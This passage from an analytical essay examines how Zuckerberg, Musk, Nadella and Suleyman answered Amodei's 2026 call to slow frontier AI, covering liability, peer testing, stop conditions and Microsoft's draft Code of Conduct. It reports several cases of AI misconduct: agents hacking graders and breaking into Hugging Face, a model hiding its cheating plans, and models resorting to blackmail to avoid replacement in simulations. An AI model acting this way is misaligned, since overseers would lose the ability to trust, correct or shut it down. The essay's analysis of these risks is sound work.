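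The settlement came years after a generation of teenagers had grown up on the platforms, and its $18 billion is about an eighth of what Meta planned to spend on computing capacity in 2026 alone. Zuckerberg could still cite it as proof that liability can penalize companies heavily. But the settlement undermines the argument about customers. If the states were right, people kept using a product that harmed them, and heavy use was part of the harm. An agent that flatters its users or makes them dependent on it could likewise be very popular while harming them.

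Liability is weakest against the harms that worry Amodei most, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, and that its maker is worth $2 trillion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the maker's expected loss is at most $2 billion, so a company that thinks only about its own money would spend no more than that to remove the risk. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If the harm were bad enough to shut down the courts, or to leave nobody to sue, liability would do nothing.

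Governments could partly fix this by requiring AI companies to insure against large losses, or by fining them for taking risks before those risks cause damage. Either measure would need a law that applied to every lab, and Zuckerberg does not call for one in his post.

### The best case for Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg can concede most of this and still oppose a coordinated slowdown, because a flawed market may be better than a flawed agreement. The companies with the best models would have the most influence over an agreement's terms, and they could choose a limit on the rate of improvement that would legally keep Meta behind them. In his August letter, he rejected the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". A slowdown that kept the current leaders ahead would be a small step toward such concentration, and he has argued since 2025 that AI should give power to individuals.

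This objection is serious, but it applies more to some kinds of slowdown than others. A pause only for models above a set level of capability would help Meta catch up, and Zuckerberg has not said whether he would accept one. Meta also has a weaker claim to be the victim of a cartel than a start-up or a university would. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

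His other good argument is that a lab can act on a problem as soon as it sees one, as Meta did not need permission to delay Muse, whereas Amodei's second and third steps depend on governments and could take years or fail. A habit of waiting for agreement would also give every company an excuse to do nothing. If all the leading labs were as ready to stop as Zuckerberg says they should be, there would be less need for an agreement.

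Zuckerberg's rivals are less likely to be ready to stop if stopping would make them fall behind. Yank-Jacobs argues that Anthropic's strategy is to build the best models to the highest safety standards, so that rivals must match those standards to compete. A strong competitor that spends less time on safeguards can undermine this strategy by taking customers, and he thinks Meta is now strong enough to do so. How much Zuckerberg's rivals would be harmed by waiting therefore depends partly on what Zuckerberg does.

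Amodei spoke on the same day as the post, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. He was repeating his own case, not replying to Zuckerberg directly. He compared AI companies with car makers and said that when one company has a safety incident, the others should examine their own operations instead of attacking it: "let's look at our own record". That is good advice in a case like Irregular's, where one lab's disclosure points to a fault at another. The remark also works as a reply to Zuckerberg's boast about Muse, since Amodei was conceding that Anthropic had faults too.

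Amodei's second point was that companies could get much more out of AI even if it stopped improving altogether, which he does not want. He said they are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of what it could already do for them. If that is roughly right, customers would lose little during a slowdown, and AI companies could keep growing by selling better products built on their existing models. He gave the estimate on stage, with no calculation behind it. The estimate is also more reassuring for Anthropic, which already sells one of the strongest models, than for a company that hopes to win customers by building a better one.

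### What Zuckerberg has ruled out

Zuckerberg has ruled out a voluntary agreement among AI companies to slow down together, and he has not changed his mind as Meta's position has improved. Forlini reported that when Meta released Muse Wonder in October, Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that Meta had reached the frontier and again rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Forlini calls this a weakest-link problem, in which a slowdown works only as well as its least willing member allows. She concludes that Meta's refusal could effectively mean no slowdown at all. That slightly overstates the problem, because the labs ahead of Meta could still slow down for about as long as Meta needed to catch up. That time shrinks as Meta's models improve, and Muse Wonder has already shortened it. A law would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed.

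Zuckerberg has not ruled out joint action on safety. Within days of telling NBC that the industry did not need to coordinate, he wrote the first draft of the accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role. According to *This is a start* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang, then sent a draft to other executives. The accord covers safety practices such as audits and has no penalties or timetable. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

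Zuckerberg seems to object to agreements about speed but accept agreements about safety practices, at least loose ones that he has helped write. In November, Meta did not join several of its rivals in signing the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety.

Zuckerberg has left open a pause by Meta alone, but he has not named a capability, test result or kind of incident that would make Meta stop training. Meta's one example is a product that it released later than planned. His post does not mention a legal limit on the pace of development, though his earlier warnings about delaying American releases suggest that he would oppose one. Nothing he has promised would require Meta to slow down if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to do so.

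## Musk: support for slowing down while xAI expands

Unlike Zuckerberg, Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. He has said since 2023 that he would like advanced AI development to slow down, while building a frontier AI company from scratch. His explanation for doing both has barely changed, but the slowdown he asks for has become much smaller.

### The 2023 letter and the founding of xAI

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter of 22 March 2023 that Musk signed, called for a public and verifiable six-month pause that included all key actors. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. AI labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Musk was the most famous signatory, and his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which organised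 the letter.

No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said the following month that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk later said he had expected the letter to fail and had signed it to put his view on record.

He was already preparing to compete. He incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. The filing came to light only in April, along with reports that he had bought about 10,000 chips for training AI models. Most people who saw his name on the letter therefore did not know he was about to start the kind of work he was asking others to pause.

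The pause would also barely have restricted xAI. A newcomer could have trained models freely up to the level of GPT-4, and xAI needed more than six months to get near that level. Its first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023 and scored 73 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 86 per cent for GPT-4. Signing the letter therefore cannot count as Musk accepting a limit on his own company, but it does not show that he signed in order to catch up either. He did not write the letter, and GPT-4 was the obvious threshold because it was the strongest model available.

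When xAI launched publicly in July 2023, Musk said he would pause the development of really advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build good AI instead. He wanted xAI's models to be as curious as possible and try to understand the universe, because he thought such a system would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. He also wanted a third company to compete with Google and OpenAI. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left it in 2018.

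### Participant instead of spectator

Musk has never played down the danger of AI much. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 to 20 per cent, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20 per cent. In June 2025 he told a gathering of start-up founders that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would arrive with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. PC Gamer quotes a post on X in which he said that he had resisted AI for too long and "Now it is game on."

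He gave the same account in October 2026 to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, he said that the threat to human survival remained, that no individual could stop the race, and that taking part might at least give him some way to correct its course.

This reasoning works only if xAI reduces the danger more than the added competition increases it, and Musk himself described two cases in which that did not happen. He told Isaacson that he had helped found OpenAI to break the technology giants' hold on AI, and that its later commercial turn set off the race. He added that the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, in order to make AI safer, intensified the competition for computing power. He did not explain why xAI, which he also founded to make AI safer, should turn out differently.

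Musk was blunter with his own staff. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, and Musk addressed Cursor's employees the same day. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported that he told them SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing. He also said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, replied that if nobody can control it, it makes no difference who builds it first.

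Judging by the Isaacson interview, Musk's answer is that the builder still chooses what the system values before people lose control of it. He expects a superintelligence that cares about truth and is curious about the world to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and leaving them alone. If so, the argument makes sense, but Musk has no evidence that a system would keep its early values as it became vastly more capable. He also has no evidence that curiosity would make it kind, and curious people have put chimpanzees in laboratories as well as reserves.

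xAI also has not shown that it can reliably give a model good values. In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI's staff had to remove the posts. Fortune (2025) judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety because he was eager to catch up with OpenAI.

Musk's theory also gives him less reason than Amodei to want a slowdown. Amodei wants to give researchers time to learn how to keep AI under control. If control is bound to fail, the extra time is useful only for instilling better values first. Musk also thinks delay has a financial cost. He told Isaacson that the US government cannot fix its deficit from within and that "AI and robots" will have to do it (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*).

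### "Dario is right", and the terms he added

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, Musk sounded resigned. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) describes an interview he recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In an interview published by *The Economist* that same week, he proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and review one another's most advanced models before release. The government would step in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

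Musk replied to Amodei's essay on 12 September, within hours of its publication (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). His entire reply was "Dario is right", while Altman's was longer (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Musk made no promises, whereas Altman had promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee.

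Two days later he gave more detail by video at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (IBTimes, 2026) reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. They would look for models that could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, or that deliberately deceived people. He described the present system as "grading your own homework". According to the Chinese news service Cailian Press, he wanted the scheme to become global soon and called China's participation essential.

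In the October interview, Musk proposed that each lab give its main competitors full access to a new model a week before release. If they found that people could use it to build a nuclear bomb, its developer would have to postpone the release and fix the problem. He argued that this would be more reliable than review by officials, because laws take years to write and models change within weeks.

Musk's scheme avoids one weakness of Amodei's embedded evaluators, which is Karpf's worry that testers who work alongside a lab's engineers will end up wanting jobs there. Rival companies already employ people with the necessary skills and would be eager to find faults. But a company that can delay a competitor's product by reporting a danger has a reason to exaggerate, and Musk has not said who would settle a dispute about whether a danger was real. Competition law is also a problem, as it is for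 Amodei's second step, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back one another's products.

Chinese participation would be harder still. A week of full access would give Chinese labs time to collect many outputs from an American model for distillation. Washington has also recently been restricting access. In June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Musk called for American and Chinese labs to cooperate a week before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, and experts thought a sweeping AI agreement between the two was unlikely, according to *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026).

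The bigger limitation is that Musk's scheme applies only to releases. As with Meta's delay of Muse, a developer that postponed a release could still train a successor and use the unreleased model in its own research. The scheme also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Peer testing would slow frontier development only if rivals kept finding dangers that took a long time to fix.

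In 2023 Musk asked AI companies to halt training for at least six months, and in 2026 he asked them to test models for a week before release. Both times he wanted the companies to act first and the government to step in if they failed to. He may have concluded that the companies would not agree to more than a week. He has not said which of Amodei's three steps he accepts, or how much slower he thinks progress should be.

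He has also become doubtful about including OpenAI. He named it as a participant in September, but when Isaacson asked in October whether the scheme could include it, he said this would be difficult because OpenAI had used up its credibility. He was more positive about Anthropic. Before SpaceX rented computing power to Anthropic, Musk met the company's senior staff to see whether any of them set off his "evil detector", and found them practical and careful. A testing agreement that left out OpenAI would exempt one of the three companies that make the strongest public models.

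### Grok and Colossus after the endorsement

In the week after he endorsed Amodei's essay, Musk was personally overseeing the expansion of SpaceX's data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. The first of them, Colossus, was built in 122 days in 2024. He has since said the company has added more than a million AI chips, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site that summarised a *New York Times* report of 23 November. The site also reported a plan, announced that month, to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas.

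*Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity running at the end of September and aimed for 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year. The company spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter. Someone who expected a general slowdown within months would probably not build so fast, though the chips used to train new models can also run existing ones for customers.

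Musk had been trying to catch up all year. In March he said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from its foundations (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). In July he conceded that Anthropic was ahead and said "I was clearly wrong" about it (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). The purchase of Cursor was meant to close the gap (Pearl, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, 2026).

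For a few weeks it looked as if he might succeed. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in mid-August that Grok 4.6 had scored about the same as one of OpenAI's best models on a widely watched index and just behind Anthropic's. Musk expected Grok 4.7 three to four weeks later, in the first half of September, and predicted that it would "exceed all current models". So when he agreed with Amodei, he probably expected to be leading the race or close to it.

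By autumn he was less hopeful. On 10 November, according to International Business Times UK, he said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, between mid-January and mid-February 2027. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until January, which would give Grok 5 a little longer in the lead if it got there. Musk did not offer to delay Grok 5 in return.

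Musk also changed how xAI used its chips. Faisal reports that he told staff to judge a chip by the money it earned instead of by benchmark scores. He warned that staff who wasted chips while the company was behind could lose their jobs. In August he briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". xAI closed its AI companions project in September, disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator in November, and moved engineers onto Grok's core features.

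### Why SpaceX might lose from a slowdown

Until May 2026, Musk's only stake in a slowdown was that Grok would catch up if the leading labs slowed down and xAI did not. That month, SpaceX began renting computing power to Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), whose title quotes Musk's criticism of Anthropic's chatbot, reports that Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for this. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects to do in December. Google pays somewhat less than $1 billion a month for its share. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls this a paradox, because Musk earns his AI revenue by supporting the companies he wants to beat.

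These sums are large even for SpaceX. Its AI division brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, about 52 per cent of the company's revenue, and Anthropic paid an estimated $5 billion of that. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay about $9.3 billion a quarter. In November Musk predicted that Anthropic would want another 10 gigawatts, about four and a half times what SpaceX had running at the end of October.

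A slowdown could therefore hurt him. If Anthropic trained its models more slowly and needed a third less capacity, SpaceX would lose about $1 billion a month. Amodei's slowdown might reduce demand by far less, since companies would keep training models and have more customers to serve. But Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice once the initial terms end, in January and March 2027, and investors who bought SpaceX shares after its June 2026 flotation would notice if it did.

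Anthropic is due to use all of the first Colossus data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If Anthropic returned those chips to SpaceX during a pause that did not bind xAI, Musk could use them to train Grok to compete with Claude. He would gain a chance to catch up but lose a very large and predictable income. His instructions to staff about earning money from each chip suggest that he currently prefers the income.

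The agreements also give Musk a way to slow a leading lab himself, since SpaceX can also end them with 90 days' notice. Musk, who thinks the frontier is moving dangerously fast, could start by selling less computing power to Anthropic, the company he considers to be in front. He would no doubt answer that Anthropic would rent it elsewhere, and in time it would, but it would have less for some months. He has given no sign of wanting to sell Anthropic less and is trying to sell it more.

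### Three readings of Musk

One interpretation is that Musk sincerely wants a pause but will race until one binds everyone. He was paying for AI safety research in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI, and has described the danger in much the same way since. In August 2024 he also backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have bound xAI. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Musk called it a tough call but said that California should probably pass it. The governor vetoed the bill, so xAI never had to comply with it, but Musk supported it when that was unpopular in his industry and offered xAI no obvious advantage.

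This reading is hard to reconcile with how little Musk has done of what he could do alone. He could give Anthropic a week with the next Grok before its release without Chinese companies, a treaty or trust in OpenAI. He trusts Anthropic's staff, and they are already his customers. He could also have promised to admit embedded evaluators, as Altman did on the day of the essay. Someone who will not slow down alone for fear of losing ground can still take steps like these, because they would set him back very little.

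A less flattering explanation is that Musk supports a slowdown because it would help him overtake the leaders. In 2023 he signed a letter whose terms would have stopped OpenAI and left xAI free to work. His dispute with OpenAI also fits this explanation. He has sued to stop it from becoming a conventional business, and in February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for control of it. Whatever the merits of his safety complaints, he would have gained commercially if either attempt had succeeded. His doubts about letting OpenAI into a testing scheme may have the same motive.

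This explanation was stronger in 2023 than it is now. When Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, he expected to have the best model within days, and most of his AI income came from a company that was proposing to slow down. If his only aim had been to overtake Anthropic, he would not have rented more than 220,000 chips to Anthropic.

Grech thinks the endorsement carries no commitment. Two days after it, Trump called the premise of Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy", and Grech points out that neither Musk nor Altman defended the position they had just taken. He sees the same pattern in the 2023 letter, after which Musk built the kind of system it warned about. In his view, Musk calls AI dangerous only when he can do so without risking anything, including the president's goodwill.

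Grech overlooks the All-In Summit, where Musk argued for joint testing with China on the same day as Trump's attack. Musk was not silent, but he did not defend slowing down, and he proposed nothing that would require xAI to act before the others did. He remains as free to train Grok 5 as he was before he agreed with Amodei, apart from whatever xAI's own safety framework requires.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about a binding proposal, and the predictions depend on the kind of proposal.

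| If the best explanation is that ... | A law limits how fast every company may improve its models | A law stops only models above a set level |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wants a pause that binds everyone | He supports it, although it may keep Grok behind | He supports it, and stops when Grok reaches the level |
| Musk gains when the leaders slow | He opposes it, or wants an exemption for companies that are behind | He supports it until Grok gets close to the level |
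| His endorsement carries no commitment | He praises the aim, disputes the terms and keeps training | He does the same |

A limit on everyone's rate of improvement is a better test of Musk's support for slowing down, because it could end his chance of winning. The waiting period between models in Amodei's proposed law comes close to being such a limit, and Musk could endorse it with another brief statement.

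The evidence best supports the view that Musk's endorsement commits him to nothing, because this describes what he has said and done since September without guessing at his motives. He may still mean it. His support for SB 1047, the only specific law he has backed that would have restricted his own company, suggests that he would accept compulsory safety testing, particularly if competitors did the testing. He has never accepted a specific limit on how fast Grok may improve, and he would probably object to one by arguing that OpenAI would cheat or that officials would be too slow. He has already made both arguments against less demanding schemes.

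## Microsoft: Nadella and Suleyman on pacing and human control

Satya Nadella answered Amodei on Sunday 13 September, a day after Musk did and at much greater length. He welcomed slowing down for the sake of safety, then spent much of his post on who will own AI and profit from it. Microsoft has a strong commercial interest in both issues because it builds its own models, holds a large stake in OpenAI and sells other companies' models to businesses.

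### Nadella's reply to Amodei

Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reproduces much of Nadella's post on X. He wrote that, in any pursuit of superintelligence, AI that is not "helping humanity and under human control" is "not worth pursuing". Zuckerberg and Musk could both agree with this without changing anything they do. It is demanding only because "not worth pursuing" means giving up the work, whereas most companies promise to add safeguards and continue. Nadella did not explain how anyone would tell that a system had failed to meet this standard.

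Nadella's support for a slowdown is limited to a few phrases. Microsoft "welcomes" research like Amodei's and the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal". It also welcomes embedded evaluators and other attempts to turn safety ideas into working mechanisms instead of "just talk". Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) focused on the remark about evaluators.

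If Nadella meant this literally, he accepts Amodei's main principle, that the pace of development should depend on how long alignment takes. Zuckerberg rejects that principle because he thinks competition will produce alignment anyway. Nadella welcomed pacing in general but did not promise it for Microsoft's own models. Unlike Altman, he did not offer to let evaluators into his company.

In the rest of the post, Nadella says he wants AI's benefits "diffused broadly across countries, communities, and companies", with closed and open-source models existing side by side. He wrote that the governance of frontier AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and must involve many countries and fields, including academia. He also wants companies that use AI to keep control of their "unique and tacit knowledge", meaning what their staff know from experience and may never have written down.

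Nadella's demand for broad representation could delay a slowdown. Amodei's second step involves only a few companies because only a few train frontier models. If many governments and universities had to help write the terms, the talks would take much longer, and the models would keep improving in the meantime. But Nadella has a good reason for the demand, because the companies with the best models would otherwise write the rules, which Zuckerberg also fears. The few companies that train frontier models could slow down first while a wider group worked out the permanent rules, but Nadella did not propose this.

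Nadella's point about companies' knowledge has nothing to do with pace, since a bank can own a model trained on its records however fast the frontier moves, and more to do with what Microsoft sells. He wrote that every organisation should have its own "hill-climbing machine", a system that keeps improving in small steps. Microsoft had used the same phrase in June to launch Frontier Tuning, a service that trains Microsoft's models on a customer's own work. *The last thing any of us want* (Moore, 2026) reported that in the same month Nadella warned that a few dominant AI systems could "hollow out entire industries", and compared the moment to the early years of globalisation. He may well be sincere, but the warning also supports Microsoft's sales pitch for Frontier Tuning.

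Two weeks after his reply to Amodei, Nadella called the AI industry "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people want to see AI's benefits (Endicott, 2026, *I think we are way too self-obsessed*). He seems to care more about how widely people use AI than about how fast the best models improve. That makes him easier to persuade than Zuckerberg, because slower progress at the frontier would not stop AI from spreading.

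### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's model-building, has been talking about control for much longer. He co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, in 2010 and joined Microsoft in 2024. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* is about containment, his word for keeping a powerful technology under human control. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, he told reporters that he did not rule out a pause and that people would have to consider one very seriously within about five years. In a governance blueprint at the time, Microsoft also called human control of AI "a first-order priority" and said technology companies should not be left to design the guardrails alone.

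Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself. A new agreement removed that restriction, and on 6 November Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, announced a team to build humanist superintelligence, his name for very capable AI that stays limited, controllable and in the service of people. It would solve particular problems and mostly keep to particular fields, such as medicine and clean energy. He contrasts it with an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

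Suleyman argues that a superintelligence would keep improving itself, so people would have to keep containing and aligning it for as long as it existed. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do this, and so would the people he calls "the crazy garage tinkerers". He writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how they could do it. He therefore proposes building systems that work in one field and have little autonomy. These would need less containment because they would have fewer ways to escape control and would be easier to test.

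His main example supports this less than it seems to. He cites MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It solved 85 per cent of them, while human doctors, working without colleagues, reference books or the internet, solved about 20 per cent. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other models, and it reached that score by directing o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was among the most capable of its day. Microsoft had restricted what the system did, but the system still depended on a frontier model. If that is typical, laboratories will need unbounded models to make bounded ones, and they could still race to build them even if all their products were humanist.

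Suleyman's plans have since broadened. In June 2026 he announced seven new models, including a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and a model that writes software. He called the wider project "a superintelligence lab", said its job was "to push the frontier", and expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow another thousandfold within three years. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* reports that he also promised to keep developers "at the absolute frontier". A joint project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to build a medical model fits the 2025 essay, but the rest of the launch seems much like those of other labs.

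In the essay, Suleyman also describes the obstacle to slowing down as a "collective action problem", in which less safe superintelligences may develop faster and operate more freely than safe ones. A company that takes care is then likely to lose to one that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone took care. He thinks the answer is "meaningful coordination" between companies and governments. He said Microsoft was not building superintelligence at any cost, but he did not say what it would do if that coordination did not happen.

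### When Microsoft would stop

He was more specific a month later, telling Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that could run away from it. He repeated the idea to Axios on 30 November 2026, saying that "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that in that case "we should stop entirely", since the goal is to improve human wellbeing. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) interprets this as advice to AI companies in general, and adds that he wanted more safeguards and a measured pace of innovation.

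Suleyman describes a conditional stop that is strong on its face. It applies to a single system that Microsoft cannot align. That is easier to imagine happening than the condition for Anthropic's version, which applies if the company comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Zuckerberg says a laboratory with a problem should take the time it needs, but he has never talked about abandoning a model.

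The words "can't align" make Suleyman's rule hard to apply. A company does not know whether it can align a model before building it, and rarely learns afterwards that it cannot. When the model misbehaves in some tests, the company trains it again and it misbehaves less. Nobody proves that another round of training would fail, so a company that wants to continue always has a reason to try again. A usable version of the rule would name a test result and the number of attempts allowed, or give the decision to somebody outside the company, but Suleyman has offered neither.

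His 2025 essay makes this awkward, because if nobody has a reassuring answer about controlling superintelligence, his rule seems to forbid building it now. He could fairly reply that Microsoft's present models are nowhere near superintelligence, and that he proposes to build a kind people can control. But then the rule restricts nothing Microsoft is doing today, and will apply only when its models are much better and it has spent much more on them.

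Suleyman has also asked for less from the industry than Amodei has. On 14 September he told Fortune that it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate, which he defined as "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman and other laboratory heads had discussed safety and the pace of development for years, but that Suleyman would not say whether Microsoft was part of a safety pact Altman had hinted at. Suleyman dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame".

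Disclosure would make limits easier to agree on, but it would not by itself slow development, because a company could truthfully report every month that its models were improving faster than ever.

Suleyman was less enthusiastic about embedded evaluators than Nadella had been the day before. He told Fortune that laboratories had been floating the idea for years and listed the obstacles: finding a neutral third party, deciding what the evaluators would do, setting a start date, and settling the details with regulators. These are real problems, but they do not prevent a willing company from starting, since Anthropic had evaluators at work by November. A company does not need regulators' approval to give outsiders office space and access to its systems.

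### The draft Code of Conduct

On the day of that interview, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Nadella had promised in his post. The 37-page document sets out how Microsoft's own models should behave. Suleyman told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts and that Microsoft had been working on it for five to six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft therefore began it in the spring, before the July break-in at Hugging Face and well before Amodei's essay. It was not written in response to the call for a slowdown, though it came out during that debate.

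The central idea is that human control ranks above a model's capability, autonomy and success at a task. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, summarised this order in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Several rules follow from this ranking.

- A model must never resist correction or shutdown.
- It must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must not hide its reasoning, as Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, noted.
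- If it can finish a task only by getting around the rules, it must fail the task.

The last rule matters most because it addresses a problem that has already occurred. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. If the grader checks only the answer, an agent that breaks into a database to find it scores as well as one that works it out. Over millions of attempts, the agent learns to treat rules as obstacles. OpenAI's agents had tried to hack their grader in July. Under Microsoft's Code, any violation counts as a failure, so an agent that broke in would get no credit, however good its answer was.

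This works only when the grader detects the violation. If it misses some, training rewards agents that cheat without getting caught. OpenAI's researchers saw something similar in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. Microsoft's ban on hidden reasoning targets the same problem, but it is hard to enforce because hidden reasoning is hard to detect.

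Microsoft gave the public six weeks, until late October, to comment on the Code. Suleyman mentioned open questions such as whether an AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. After the comment period, Microsoft will use the Code in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. The models Microsoft launched in 2026 were therefore built without it.

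The Code governs how models behave and doesn't limit how fast Microsoft builds them. The company could follow every rule and still train a model ten times larger next year. A model that accepts shutdown is safer than one that resists it, but it is just as useful for designing its successor, and Amodei's first reason for slowing down is AI that builds better AI. The Code could still affect the pace indirectly if Microsoft refused to train a larger model until the present one reliably obeyed the rules. That would supply the test that Suleyman's stop condition lacks. Neither he nor Nadella has said that Microsoft would use the Code that way.

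It also covers only the models Microsoft makes. Microsoft's customers also use more capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its products, and those companies have their own rules.

### The quarrel with Anthropic over Claude

On 16 September, two days after the Code came out, Suleyman published an essay accusing Anthropic of making its models harder to control. He criticised Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape how Claude thinks and behaves. *We must not sleepwalk* (Constantin, 2026) sets out his argument. The constitution raises the possibility that Claude is conscious and has interests of its own. Claude learns this in training and repeats it persuasively in the first person, and people then take its words as a sign of an inner life. Suleyman calls the result "an epistemic hall of mirrors". He argues that an AI that believes its welfare and rights are under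 attack could become impossible to control.

Microsoft's Code states that the company's AI is "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for models, whereas Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

Suleyman's argument does not depend on his being right about consciousness, because training can teach a model to act as though it had interests to defend whether or not it feels anything. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, he objects to the training choice. In August 2025 he called the study of model welfare "dangerous" because it would feed people's delusions and make them more dependent on chatbots (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is ‘Dangerous’*). By September 2026 his main worry had become losing control.

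There are two good replies to Suleyman. First, Claude's constitution does not permit resistance. Suleyman objects to a passage that invites Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help, but the same document asks Claude not to undermine people who legitimately want to stop or retrain it. A model can decline a job and still accept shutdown, so Microsoft and Anthropic ask for nearly the same thing on shutdown. Second, a model can resist its replacement without a constitution that hints at consciousness. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in simulated offices where they learned that someone planned to replace them. Models from all of these companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to prevent it, though most had not been trained like Claude. Suleyman could still argue that such hints make matters worse, and no one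 has yet tested that properly.

The dispute affects a pause because the second step of Amodei's plan requires rival companies to agree on common safety standards. Microsoft and Anthropic disagree on what a well-aligned model should believe about itself. Suleyman said on 1 December that Microsoft would not copy Anthropic's welfare measures and that he would oppose them as long as he held his job. The companies could leave the subject out of a shared standard and cover only testable matters, such as whether a model accepts shutdown, but if each side insisted on its own view, the standards would take much longer to write.

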